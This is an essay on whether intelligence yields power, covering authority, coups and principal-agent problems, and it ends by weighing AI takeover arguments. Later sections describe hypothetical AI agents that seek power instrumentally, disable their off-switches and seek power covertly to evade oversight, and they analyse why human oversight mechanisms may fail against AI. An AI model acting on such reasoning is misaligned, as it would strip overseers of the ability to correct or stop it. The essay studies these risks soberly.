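A board can make someone chief executive only because thousands of employees will take orders from whoever it names. Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that power generally works this way. He thinks people become powerful mainly because many others trust them or accept their authority and therefore cooperate with them, and much less because they are better at scheming. His example is Donald Trump, whose power comes from leading a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. An American general can carry out Trump's orders without thinking he is the best strategist in the country.

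Patel thinks games have misled our intuitions. In Go, the players start with an empty board and the stones go wherever the players put them, so the better thinker usually wins. Soldiers and civil servants, however, can refuse orders. Patel also mentions Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died poor and lies in an unmarked grave. Having many people like Trevithick helped Britain build an empire, but it did little for him. He may never have wanted to rule anybody, though, so his poverty is better evidence about whether intelligence brings wealth than about whether it brings power.

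Patel doubts that getting better at coding will make AI systems powerful. But he accepts that they could seek power, and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has.

### Objections from Patel's readers

One reader objected that Patel treats intelligence as abstract and technical ability, when power often depends on a wider range of skills. This is fair, because people have to learn how to judge a group's mood or flatter a donor, and learning is part of intelligence. But someone can be outstanding at these social skills and only fairly good at everything else, so the most charming person in a country is unlikely to be the most intelligent overall.

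Someone with an IQ of 70 might be unable to win a presidential election, but hereditary rulers can hold office with far less ability than that. Henry VI became king of England in 1422, before he was nine months old. In 1453 he fell into a stupor that lasted more than a year, and he did not recognise his own newborn son. He remained king throughout, while others governed in his name. A ruler may therefore need very little intelligence to hold office, though using its powers takes a fair amount.

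### Tradition, charisma and law

The German sociologist Max Weber noted in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922) that power can rest on anything, but he thought a state also needs people to believe in its right to command. This belief explains why people might obey even a baby. *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) gives three grounds for it: tradition, charisma and legal rules.

Where authority rests on tradition, people obey because they and their ancestors always have. Henry's claim to the throne depended on who his father was, and a cleverer baby with a different father would not have had it. Intelligence can still help a traditional ruler keep the throne, as Henry's later career suggests, since he lost it twice.

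Weber used "charisma" to mean an extraordinary personal quality that inspires devotion, and he found it in prophets, war leaders and popular orators. Intelligence probably matters most here, because followers respond to the person and a clever speaker has more ways to impress them. But they may be responding to something other than intelligence. Joan of Arc was probably very bright, judging by her answers at her trial, yet French soldiers followed her to Orléans in 1429 largely because they believed God had sent her.

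Under legal authority, people obey whoever holds an office according to the rules. The American constitution requires a president to be a natural-born citizen, at least 35 years old and a resident for 14 years, but it has no test of ability. Other rules do select for intelligence. For about 1,300 years, imperial China chose many of its officials by an examination that required learning and a good memory. Even there, a brilliant candidate had no authority until the state appointed him, and the emperor had never taken the examination.

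Weber thought that people obey out of fear of punishment and hope for rewards as well as belief, and that a ruler's officials also obey to keep their salaries and status. He added that the three grounds rarely occur in pure form. An elected president, for example, may benefit from all of them at once.

### Why even tyrants need to persuade someone

In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume was surprised by how easily a few people govern the many. He reasoned that the governed are always physically stronger, so their rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". A Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like cattle, but he still had to win over the guards who forced them to obey.

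Hume argued that fear can strengthen a ruler's authority but cannot create it, because a tyrant can hurt very few people with his own hands. His subjects fear him because they expect others to carry out his orders, and each of those others may obey for the same reason. Hume said much the same of wisdom. The public may love a wise king, but if he held no public position, his wisdom would influence only the people around him.

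This argument depends on how little one person can do alone. In *Original Contract*, another of his essays, Hume limits a man's natural force to his strength and courage. A reader replying to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks AI could escape this limit. The reader argues that people have to combine their different abilities, so power goes to whoever is best placed to direct the group. A great physicist may understand little about politics, while Trump has authority but little idea what physics and technology would let him do with it. An AI system could combine both kinds of understanding and run as thousands of nearly identical copies that pursue the same goals.

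Such a system would not need guards in Hume's sense if its copies cooperated and could do the necessary work. This objection is serious, but it applies only once the copies can manage without people. Until then, they depend on human workers for electricity, computers and repairs, and those workers can refuse.

### One hundred officers

Hume's guards obey partly because of what they expect the other guards to do, which can keep a ruler in place even if everyone would prefer someone else.

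Suppose two generals, Adler and Brandt, both claim command of an army with 100 officers. Each officer must choose one without knowing what the others will choose. An officer who sides with most of the other 99 keeps her post, and one who does not loses everything, an outcome worth 0. Adler is the abler general, so officers value serving under him at 10 and under Brandt at 8.

If an officer expects the others to obey Brandt, she gets 8 by obeying him and 0 by obeying Adler. So she obeys Brandt, and the other 99 do the same. If they all expect one another to obey Adler, they all obey Adler. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that no officer can do better by changing her choice alone. Brandt's position can therefore be stable even though all 100 officers would be better off under Adler.

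Ability does have some effect. Suppose an officer thinks there is a probability p that most of the others will obey Adler. Obeying Adler is then worth 10p on average, and obeying Brandt is worth 8(1 − p), so Adler is the better choice if p is greater than 8/18, or about 44%. The table shows how this threshold changes if Adler is a better or worse general.

| Value of serving under Adler | Value of serving under Brandt | How likely Adler's success must look |
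|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | over 50% |
| 10 | 8 | over 44% |
| 16 | 8 | over 33% |
| 80 | 8 | over 9% |

Even if Adler is ten times as good as Brandt, he gets no support from officers who think he has only a 5% chance.

The officers might reason that everyone knows Adler is better and will therefore choose him. The abler general then wins, but he wins because the officers expect one another to go by ability, and they could just as well go by age, rank or family. The economist Roger Myerson, in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, illustrates this with a group of strangers who sit in a circle wearing name tags. Each secretly writes down one player's name. If all the names match, everyone gets $100, except the person they named, who gets $200. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. Just before they write, someone from outside the group puts a crown on one player's head. The crown doesn't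 change the payments, but the players will probably all name the person wearing it.

The crown gives its wearer authority only if the players gain by agreeing. When Myerson changes the rules so that players get $100 each time anyone writes their own name, they all write their own names and ignore the crown. Authority of this kind is therefore strongest where people badly need to be on the same side, as they do in an army.

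Real crowns have had the same effect. On 23 February 1981, armed civil guards seized the Spanish parliament, and a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. Some other commanders waited to see which way the army would go. Shortly after one in the morning, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and declared his opposition to the coup, which collapsed within hours. The officers didn't need to think him clever, but they did need to know that the other officers had heard him too.

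### Changing what people expect

If expectations decide who rules, a clever person can gain power by changing them. For *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 attempted coups between 1950 and 2000 and spent 300 hours interviewing coup participants. He concluded that success depends heavily on convincing soldiers that the plotters are in control and certain to win. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, soldiers find it hard to tell who is winning and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, so they look for signs of what other soldiers will do.

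This is why plotters try to capture the main radio station, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, a review of Singh's book, reports that he advises plotters to broadcast that they have already won and that the most important commanders support them, rather than waste time explaining why their cause is just. This may be a lie at first, but it can come true if enough officers believe it.

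A very small change among followers can decide whether a leader keeps command. A model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978 fits the 100 officers well. Suppose they all obey Brandt at first, but differ in how many colleagues must desert before they do. One officer will desert without waiting for anybody, another after one desertion, another after two, and so on up to 99. Each desertion then triggers the next, and Brandt loses the whole army. But if the officer who was waiting for one desertion waits for two instead, only one person deserts and Brandt stays in command.

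An intelligent rival could identify that officer and win her over beforehand. This might require a good memory for people, an understanding of what each one wants and an ability to predict their reactions, all of which are forms of intelligence. But officers who are thinking of deserting have good reason to hide it, so even a brilliant rival may lack the necessary information. Brandt can also try to influence the same people. Rank helps too. According to War on the Rocks, coups by senior generals succeed more often than those by junior officers because generals have more connections and influence.

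### Fear and respect

People without rank can also gain influence, either by frightening others or by earning their respect. Psychologists call these routes dominance and prestige. In 2001, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed that humans share dominance with other primates, but that prestige evolved because people who deferred to skilled individuals got more chances to learn from them. *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy, Henrich and colleagues, 2013) tested whether both routes work within the same group.

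Cheng's team put 191 Canadian students who did not know one another into 36 same-sex groups. Each student privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. The groups then had 20 minutes to agree on a ranking, with a $5 bonus for each member if the group did well. Afterwards, the students rated how much they feared and how much they respected each of the others. The researchers measured influence in three ways, and the table gives the correlations.

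| Measure of influence | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by other group members | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Ratings by two outside observers | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| How close the group's ranking came to the person's own | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Dominance and prestige were almost uncorrelated (0.01), and each was associated with more influence even when the researchers accounted for the other. Students whom others feared therefore did not gain influence merely by seeming competent, as the dominant students in Anderson and Kilduff's mathematics groups may have done. They did not gain it through popularity either, because group members' fear of someone had little to do with whether they liked that person, although they did like the people they respected.

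The effect on the group's decision was much smaller than the effect on people's impressions. Students may have rated anyone who seemed forceful as highly influential. The measure based on the rankings also has a weakness, because a student whose private ranking was already typical would seem influential without having persuaded anyone.

In a second study, 59 other students watched six 20-second clips of three group members while a camera tracked their eyes. They looked at a person for about 1.6 seconds longer in total for each extra point of dominance on a seven-point scale, and about 1.9 seconds longer for each extra point of prestige. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for speaking time and seating. This supports the idea that people pay attention to both dominant and prestigious people, though people also look at many things that have no power over them.

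Cheng and colleagues did not test the students' intelligence, so their study cannot show whether more intelligent people gain more prestige. Intelligence should bring prestige in groups that value it, but groups value different things. The researchers point out that an intelligent professor probably has less influence over an amateur football team than its best player does. Dominance requires even less intelligence, although a clever bully may be better at choosing threats.

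Outside the laboratory, dominance often depends on authority that someone already has, which is close to Hume's point about tyrants. Cheng's team describe how Henry Ford II, who ran the Ford Motor Company for decades, humiliated employees and reminded those who contradicted him, "My name is on the building." His employees had reason to fear him because he had inherited a position in his grandfather's company that let him dismiss them.

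### Earning authority and capturing it

Intelligence can give someone authority, as when patients follow a doctor's instructions because they believe she knows best. But this works only as far as people recognise that person's ability and trust their motives, and obvious cunning may reduce that trust. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* suggests that voters often have good reason to prefer a leader with firm, simple principles to a schemer, because they can more easily check that the principled leader will serve their interests.

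Intelligence can also be used to capture authority that people already give to an office, a uniform or a signature. The essay takes its title from computer security, where privilege escalation means gaining access that nobody intended to grant. It compares much of the power in modern societies to holding keys. A billionaire is powerful because banks act on his passwords and documents, and a clever thief who obtains them can move the same money.

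In October 1906, Wilhelm Voigt, a shoemaker who had spent much of his life in prison, put on a second-hand captain's uniform and took command of soldiers he met in Berlin. They went with him to the town hall of Köpenick, where he arrested the mayor and left with the town's cash. The soldiers obeyed because they thought he was a captain, without knowing or caring whether he was intelligent. He lost his authority once people discovered he was an impostor, and the police caught him ten days later.

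Control captured from inside an organisation can last much longer. Joseph Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922, when the post seemed largely administrative. That year Lenin described Leon Trotsky as perhaps the most capable man on the party's central committee. But Stalin used his post's influence over appointments to promote his supporters, and by 1929 Trotsky was in exile. Stalin needed political skill to see what the job made possible, but he did not need to be the most brilliant man in the party.

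Patel's argument counts strongly against the idea that people will obey whoever is cleverest. It is less reassuring about the risk of someone taking over an office, because the more readily people obey the office, the more that person can gain. Anyone who could forge Brandt's orders would command all 100 officers without persuading any of them to change sides.

Captured authority still has limits. As Hume observed, the Ottoman sultan could take any individual's life or property but could not impose new taxes, while a French king could tax as he pleased but would have found it dangerous to threaten people's lives. An impostor who took either man's place would have faced the same restriction. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson explains such limits by the fact that people can recognise a leader on the condition that he keeps certain rules. If he breaks them openly,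 everyone can expect everyone else to stop obeying. This protection is weaker against someone clever enough to break the rules unnoticed.

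## How do people direct experts who know more than they do?

Less intelligent parties often direct more intelligent ones. Ministers, shareholders and patients do it with the help of institutions, and some organisms that have no brain do it too. Biology offers examples besides a baby directing its mother, which Hinton called the only one, and some involve much firmer control than any baby has.

### Babies and their mothers

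In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that the interests of a mother and her baby partly conflict. A mother is equally related to all her children, so natural selection favours mothers who stop feeding one child when the harm to its future siblings exceeds the benefit to that child. But a child is only half as closely related to a full sibling as to itself, so selection favours children who keep demanding food until the harm to their siblings is twice the benefit to themselves.

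Suppose another month of breastfeeding would give a baby 6 units of benefit and deprive its future siblings of 10. The mother would pass on more of her genes by stopping, since 10 is more than 6, but the baby would pass on more of its own if she continued, since half of 10 is less than 6. A baby can't take milk by force, so Trivers expected it to use psychological means, such as crying as if it were hungrier than it is. *‘Optimising’ breastfeeding* (2020) describes the result as a two-way "negotiation" over the mother's resources.

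The baby's part in this negotiation is simple. *Infant cries convey both stable and dynamic information about age and identity* (2023) reports that a cry probably signals how distressed the baby is but not what is wrong, so the parent has to work out the cause. Adults notice the cry quickly, even if they have no children. *Evidence for a Caregiving Instinct* (2015) reports that their brains respond differently to a baby's cry than to an adult's cry within 100 to 200 milliseconds.

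Pet cats may exploit the same response. In 2009 Karen McComb and colleagues found that when some cats want food, they add a high-pitched sound to their purr that is similar in frequency to a baby's cry. People who heard these purrs thought they sounded more urgent than ordinary ones.

But parents can ignore a cry. Gaffney et al. (2025) found that children who were sad more often were more likely to receive help and resources, but that caregivers were less likely to respond well after a quarrel or bad behaviour. In *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, Dupré objects that Hinton relies on a maternal instinct that may not exist in the form he imagines, because many mothers bond with their babies only over time. In the mid-nineteenth century, parents in Milan left thousands of babies a year at the city's foundling hospital, often because they were poor, and many of the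 babies died.

A baby therefore has some power over its mother but doesn't control her, since it cannot determine what she does. The same may be true of much simpler animals. *Resource allocation is determined by both parents and offspring* (2020), a study of burying beetles, which feed their larvae, suggests that parents and offspring often share control over food, with the offspring gaining more control as they grow. A baby also has no authority over its parents. A father who gets up at three in the morning may accept a duty to care for his daughter without accepting that she has a right to give him orders.

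### Parasites and their hosts

The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* has much firmer control over carpenter ants. In *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection*, Hughes, Andersen and colleagues (2011) followed infected ants in a Thai rainforest. The ants nest about 20 metres up in the trees, but infected ones wander alone through the low plants, where repeated convulsions make them fall and keep them from climbing home. Around noon they bite into a vein on the underside of a leaf, usually about 25 centimetres above the soil. Healthy ants of this species never bite leaves. The infected ant's jaw muscles have wasted away, so its jaws stay locked after death. A stalk then grows out of its head and releases spores at a height where conditions suit the fungus.

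Biologists only partly understand how the fungus changes ants' behavior. Hughes and colleagues found fungal cells packed around the brains of biting ants, but none inside them. *Mechanisms behind the Madness* (2021) reports that the fungus does not enter the ant's nervous tissue until the ant is dead. The fungus probably acts through chemicals. In the preprint *The First of Us* (2025), Beckerson, Werner and colleagues identified a small protein that the fungus releases. Ants injected with it spent less time close to their nestmates and more time near the smell of an insect repellent. The team detected no effect on how the ants moved, so other substances presumably contribute to the climbing and the bite.

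This control is also very narrow. *Species-specific ant brain manipulation by a specialized fungal parasite* (2014) reports that, in the laboratory, the fungus killed every ant species tested but changed the behaviour only of those it infects in nature. A fossil leaf from Germany with similar bite marks is about 48 million years old. Natural selection has therefore had a very long time to fit such fungi to their hosts, but a fungus cannot work out how to control a new kind of ant.

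The evidence about mammals is more disputed. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite, reproduces sexually only in cats but also infects rodents and many other animals. Biologists have often reported that infected rodents lose their fear of the smell of cats, which would help the parasite get back into a cat.

Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*, found that infected mice were less afraid of almost everything. They spent more time than healthy mice near the scent of foxes, readily explored an experimenter's hand, and went close to an anaesthetised rat while healthy mice hid. The mice with the most parasite cysts in their brains tended to change the most, and the researchers think inflammation is the likely cause.

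Calvo-Urbano, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *The role of parasite-produced dopamine in Toxoplasma gondii-altered host behaviour*, defend the older view. Among the 85 rats they tested, the infected ones spent more time than the others in an area that smelled of cat urine. Genetically modified strains of the parasite that made more of an enzyme involved in producing dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, had a larger effect than modified strains that made less, but all of them had less effect than the natural strain. The researchers argue that mice are a poor test because the infection often makes them ill.

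The review *Diseases Caused by and Behaviors Associated with Toxoplasma gondii Infection* (2024) calls the attraction to cats controversial but says there is little doubt that the parasite affects rodents' behaviour. If Boillat's team is right, *Toxoplasma* makes its hosts reckless but doesn't direct them towards anything in particular, so "control" is too strong a word.

The ant fungus refutes the claim that mother and baby are the only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. It shows that control requires no intelligence, but this control isn't authority, because the ant doesn't accept that the fungus has a right to lock its jaws. Hinton could fairly reply that a parasite that kills its host is no guide to living with a superior mind. The fungus also evolved its method over millions of years, and people who direct experts have had to find quicker ones.

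### Generals and physicists, patients and surgeons

Leslie Groves, an army engineer, ran the American project to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. The scientists under him included several Nobel laureates and knew far more nuclear physics than he did. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s, understood the weapon better than almost anyone but had no say in its use. In July 1945, 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed his petition asking President Harry Truman not to use the bomb against Japan without first publishing the terms of surrender and giving Japan a chance to accept them. Groves held the petition back, and Truman apparently never saw it before the bombs fell.

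Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. The principal-agent problem is that the two may want different things, and the principal cannot see everything the agent knows or does. Adam Smith described it in 1776, when he wrote that company directors could not be expected to look after other people's money as carefully as their own.

How hard it is to direct an expert depends on what the person in charge can observe. An airline's shareholders may know nothing about running one, but its profits give them a rough measure of its managers' performance. A foreign minister has no such measure and relies on the ministry's own officials even to find out what has gone wrong. A patient is unconscious while the surgeon operates and may never learn whether the operation was necessary.

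People who know more are often more intelligent too, though a brilliant patient may have a surgeon of ordinary intelligence. Swedish doctors had scored well above the average man in the conscription tests, so a typical patient there probably has a doctor who is both better informed and more intelligent.

### What keeps the less expert party in charge

Owners have the last word over their assets, even when someone else understands those assets better. An architect may know more about a house than the client, but the client owns the land and pays the bills. Owners have less control when many people share the ownership. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means judged that managers effectively controlled 44% of the 200 largest American companies outside finance, because no shareholder owned enough to challenge them.

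Dismissing an expert requires even less expertise. In April 1951 President Truman, who had no university degree, dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who had graduated first in his class at West Point. MacArthur had publicly challenged Truman's policy of keeping the Korean War limited. Most Americans sided with MacArthur at first, but he gave up his command at once, and Matthew Ridgway, another experienced general, replaced him.

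Principals can also use one expert to check another. In 2017 a team at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, compared the diagnoses of 286 patients before and after a referral there. The new diagnosis was clearly different in 21% of cases, the same in only 12%, and more precise in the rest. A patient can notice that two doctors disagree without understanding either of them. Legislators do something similar with government agencies. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz pointed out in 1984 that Congress doesn't have to monitor an agency's work, because it can wait for people the agency harms to complain, which they compared to relying on fire alarms.

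The law adds punishments that the person hiring an expert could not impose alone. A surgeon who operates without consent may lose her licence or go to prison. Professional norms matter most when nobody is watching the expert. In 1963 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that patients need to trust their doctors because they cannot check what they are buying, and that society therefore expects doctors to care more about their patients' welfare than salesmen do about their customers'.

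Some results are easier to check than to produce. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 89 and 97 do. A client who couldn't design a roof can still see whether it leaks. But much expert work can't be checked this way. If a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs well, the owner still doesn't know whether the old part would have lasted another five years.

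### When does cheating pay?

Most of these supports work by making it costly for an agent to cheat. Suppose that an agent gains g by cheating and loses L if caught, and that the chance of being caught is p. The expected loss is then pL, so an agent who cares about nothing else will comply when

pL ≥ g

If g is 10 and L is 100, p must be at least 10%. (This assumes that the agent keeps the gain even when caught. If the principal could recover it, a chance of about 9% would be enough.)

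Greater expertise can lower p, the chance of being caught, because a principal may see the cheating without recognising it. Suppose a hospital manager examines half of a surgeon's cases and recognises 40% of the needless operations in that half. The surgeon's chance of being caught for a needless operation is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. If the surgeon adopts a new technique that the manager barely understands, the manager may recognise only 10% of the needless operations examined, and the chance falls to 5%.

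| Share of work examined | Cheating recognised when examined | Chance of being caught (p) | Loss needed to deter a gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 50 |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 200 |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 100 |
| 100% | 2% | 2% | 500 |

In the last row, the manager examines everything and still needs a punishment five times as severe as the original 100. A punishment that severe may not exist. Expertise can even reduce L, because an expert with three other job offers loses little by being fired.

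The certainty of being caught eventually isn't enough to deter an agent from cheating repeatedly. With a 5% risk each time, the agent is caught after 20 attempts on average. By then it has gained 200, and it loses only 100 when caught.

Norms and rivals can make up for some of this. If shame offsets 6 of the surgeon's gain from cheating, a temptation of only 4 remains, and a 4% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. If three independent reviewers would each spot cheating 4% of the time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%, but if all three overlook the same things, the chance remains 4%.

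A field experiment supports the idea that the risk of being caught matters. The economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with government money. The usual chance of an audit was about 4%, but he arranged for some villages to be told in advance that they would be audited. Engineers then dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate their true cost. Roughly 28% of the spending was missing in villages without the extra audits, and guaranteed audits cut this by about eight percentage points. Much of the money still disappeared, perhaps because an audit did not always lead to punishment.

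### Where experts get their way

Weber thought that officials usually have the upper hand over politicians. In his writing on bureaucracy, he compared the political master to a dilettante facing an expert. Even an absolute monarch could be powerless against officials who knew more. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued decrees to abolish serfdom, and according to Weber his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Officials add to their advantage by keeping what they know secret. As a remedy, Weber proposed in 1918 that Germany let parliamentary committees question officials and outside experts under oath. That would raise p without requiring politicians to become experts.

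Private clients lose out too, and economists have measured the loss for Americans who sell their houses through estate agents. An agent who keeps 1.5% of the price earns only $150 more if a house sells for an extra $10,000, so the agent may gain by persuading the owner to accept an early offer. In a 2008 paper, Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson compared nearly 100,000 house sales near Chicago, including sales of houses that estate agents owned. The agents' own houses stayed on the market about 9.5 days longer and sold for about 3.7% more, or $11,100 on a $300,000 house. Agents may look after their houses better in ways that the sales records did not show, but the difference was larger where agents had a greater advantage in information, as would be expected if they were exploiting it.

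Erin Johnson and Marit Rehavi reported in 2016 that American mothers who were doctors were almost 10% less likely to have a caesarean section than comparable mothers who were not. Financial incentives for hospitals and doctors strongly affected how often other mothers had the operation, but had little effect on how often mothers who were doctors had it.

In these cases, the experts took advantage of their clients without ruling them. The homeowner still decided whether to sell, and lost a few per cent of the price. Some experts do far more harm. Ian Paterson, a British breast surgeon, performed needless operations on healthy people after inventing or exaggerating their risk of cancer. Expert colleagues had raised concerns about his methods by 2003, but he went on operating until 2011, and a court jailed him only in 2017. In his case, it was harder to get anyone to act on the problem than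 to detect it.

An army doesn't need to know more than its government to overthrow it, because the army has the weapons. In August 1973 President Salvador Allende of Chile put General Augusto Pinochet in command of the army, believing he was loyal. Nineteen days later Pinochet took part in the coup that overthrew Allende. Allende still had the legal right to dismiss Pinochet, but he no longer had anyone who could enforce the dismissal.

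Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. If about half of all attempts fail, the threat of execution will deter plotters only if they value what they stand to lose at least as much as power. Yet most armies obey their governments most of the time. In 1962, the political scientist Samuel Finer found this more surprising than the coups. He attributed it largely to soldiers' belief in civilian rule and the public's attachment to civilian institutions, so norms seem to be much of the reason that even armed agents obey.

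### Which supports depend on a human agent?

All six supports rely on conditions that are easy to overlook because human agents usually meet them.

| Support | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Courts and police who will enforce the owner's rights |
| Dismissal | A replacement, and someone to remove an agent who refuses to leave |
| Rival experts | Experts who do not share the agent's interests or blind spots |
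| Law | An agent with money, freedom or a reputation to lose |
| Professional norms | An agent who feels shame or loyalty |
| Checkable results | A test that the principal understands and the agent cannot fake |

Because of diplomatic immunity, New York could do little until late 2002 about the unpaid parking fines of diplomats at the United Nations. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found that diplomats from more corrupt countries ran up more unpaid tickets, while those from Norway and Sweden had none. After the city began taking away offenders' diplomatic licence plates, violations fell by about 98%. Norms alone had been enough for the Norwegians and Swedes, but many of the others complied only when they faced a penalty.

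Rival experts need to be independent as well as competent. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment with 473 factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of them, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The auditors already knew how to measure pollution, but under the old system an honest one risked losing customers.

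An AI system would not meet all of these conditions. It has no salary or freedom to lose, so the law would have to punish the people who make or use it instead. It also may not feel shame. Several copies of the same system would be poor checks on one another, since they may all make the same mistake, as reviewers with the same training might.

Ownership and dismissal depend less on the agent's character, because other people enforce them. A security guard can escort even an unrepentant manager out of the building. These methods fail when the agent can win over the enforcers or do without them, as Pinochet could. Checking results depends least on the agent's character, since the principal can multiply 89 by 97 and get 8,633 no matter who supplied the factors. But checking works only when the principal can judge the result, and people often hire experts because they cannot judge it themselves.

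## Would a more intelligent system try to take control?

An expert who doesn't want power doesn't need auditors or police to keep her from taking it. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks people can build AI systems that don't want power either. According to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he expects AI to become more intelligent than people in every domain and still expects people to stay in charge.

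### LeCun's case

In their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors. Among primates that lived in groups, clever individuals could rise in rank and have more offspring. In their view, though, intelligence is only a means, like horns, and doesn't create a wish to dominate. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured those that had one. AI systems never went through that process, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

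LeCun and Zador point to other clever animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over them. LeCun told TIME in January 2024 that a drive to dominate would be "completely useless" to orangutans because they are not social animals. That is too strong, since Sumatran orangutans are fairly sociable in the wild. The elephants are the better example. Males and females are presumably about equally intelligent, so something other than intelligence must explain why the males fight for rank so much more.

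LeCun wants AI to resemble a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member". He told TIME that he is good at solving problems but has no desire to be anyone's boss, and that nobody would buy an AI that wanted to dominate. If someone built one anyway, he said, smarter and better-behaved AI would stop it, much as the police stop criminals. The interviewer objected that the police have a near-monopoly on force, which good AI would not have if anyone could download a powerful system. The comparison with staff also overlooks that brilliant employees stay subordinate partly because of contracts, the law and the risk of dismissal.

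His recent statements rely more on the limits of current AI. In Paris in September 2026, he called large language models (the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots) very limited and no path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). In Seoul on 12 October, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity, according to the Korean journalist 박 in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026). He added that AI improves gradually, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule. These points about ability would no longer be reassuring if the limits disappeared, whereas his older point about motives is supposed to hold however intelligent AI becomes.

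Some writers doubt that AI has escaped selection. *The Selfish Machine*, a forum essay, questions LeCun and Zador's premise. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) reports a warning from the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels that AI able to evolve might be dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. Developers already practise a kind of selection when they keep only the models that do well in tests. Unlike a breeder, who gets tame dogs by keeping the tamest puppies, a developer who selects for tameness may keep some models that only appear tame.

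### Why an agent might want control without a drive for it

The main reply to LeCun is that AI might seek control because it is useful for something else, which is also why Hinton expects AI to resist being switched off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lays out its parts, which fit together roughly like this:

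1. An AI agent has a final goal, something it pursues for its own sake.
2. Some things help with almost any final goal, such as staying in operation, keeping that goal unchanged, and having more resources, information and options.
3. All of these are forms of power or ways to get it.
4. An agent that is good at choosing means will therefore tend to seek power.
5. Developers cannot be confident, before they release an agent, that they have trained this tendency out of it.
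6. If the agent is far more capable than people, it will probably succeed, at their expense.

The fifth step relies partly on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. LeCun makes nearly the same claim, that intelligence does not supply goals. He finds this reassuring because people can then choose the goals, while Bostrom is worried because a system will not come to care about people simply by getting smarter.

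Russell and LeCun argued about this in public after the 2019 article. Russell described a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. If someone might switch it off on the way and it can stop that person, its best plan includes stopping them, even if it has no survival instinct. LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such a goal without adding safeguards.

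Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 100 points and there is a 1% chance that someone switches the robot off first. Its expected score is 99, and disabling the switch raises that to 100, so a penalty of 2 for touching the switch is enough to protect it. But if the same robot gets a task worth 10,000 points, with the same 1% risk, disabling the switch gains it 100, and the penalty is too small to deter it. Designers would need a penalty that grows with the stakes, or an absolute rule. They would also have to cover every action that has the same effect, such as locking the door to the room where the switch is.

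*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that power-seeking during training often produces results that developers reward. If developers penalise the power-seeking they see, they may end up rewarding agents that seek power discreetly or when nobody is watching closely.

### What the theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) expresses part of this argument mathematically. In the paper, a reward function gives every state of the world a score, and an optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible.

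In a simple example, an agent chooses between two paths. The left path leads only to state A, in which it is switched off for good. The right path lets it choose between states B, C and D. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 7, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. An agent that maximizes only the reward of its final state will go to the state worth 10, which is A in 6 of the 24 cases and on the right in the other 18. So 75% of these reward functions make it optimal to avoid being switched off, although none of them rewards survival as such. With 9 states on the right the share is 90%, and with 99 it is 99%.

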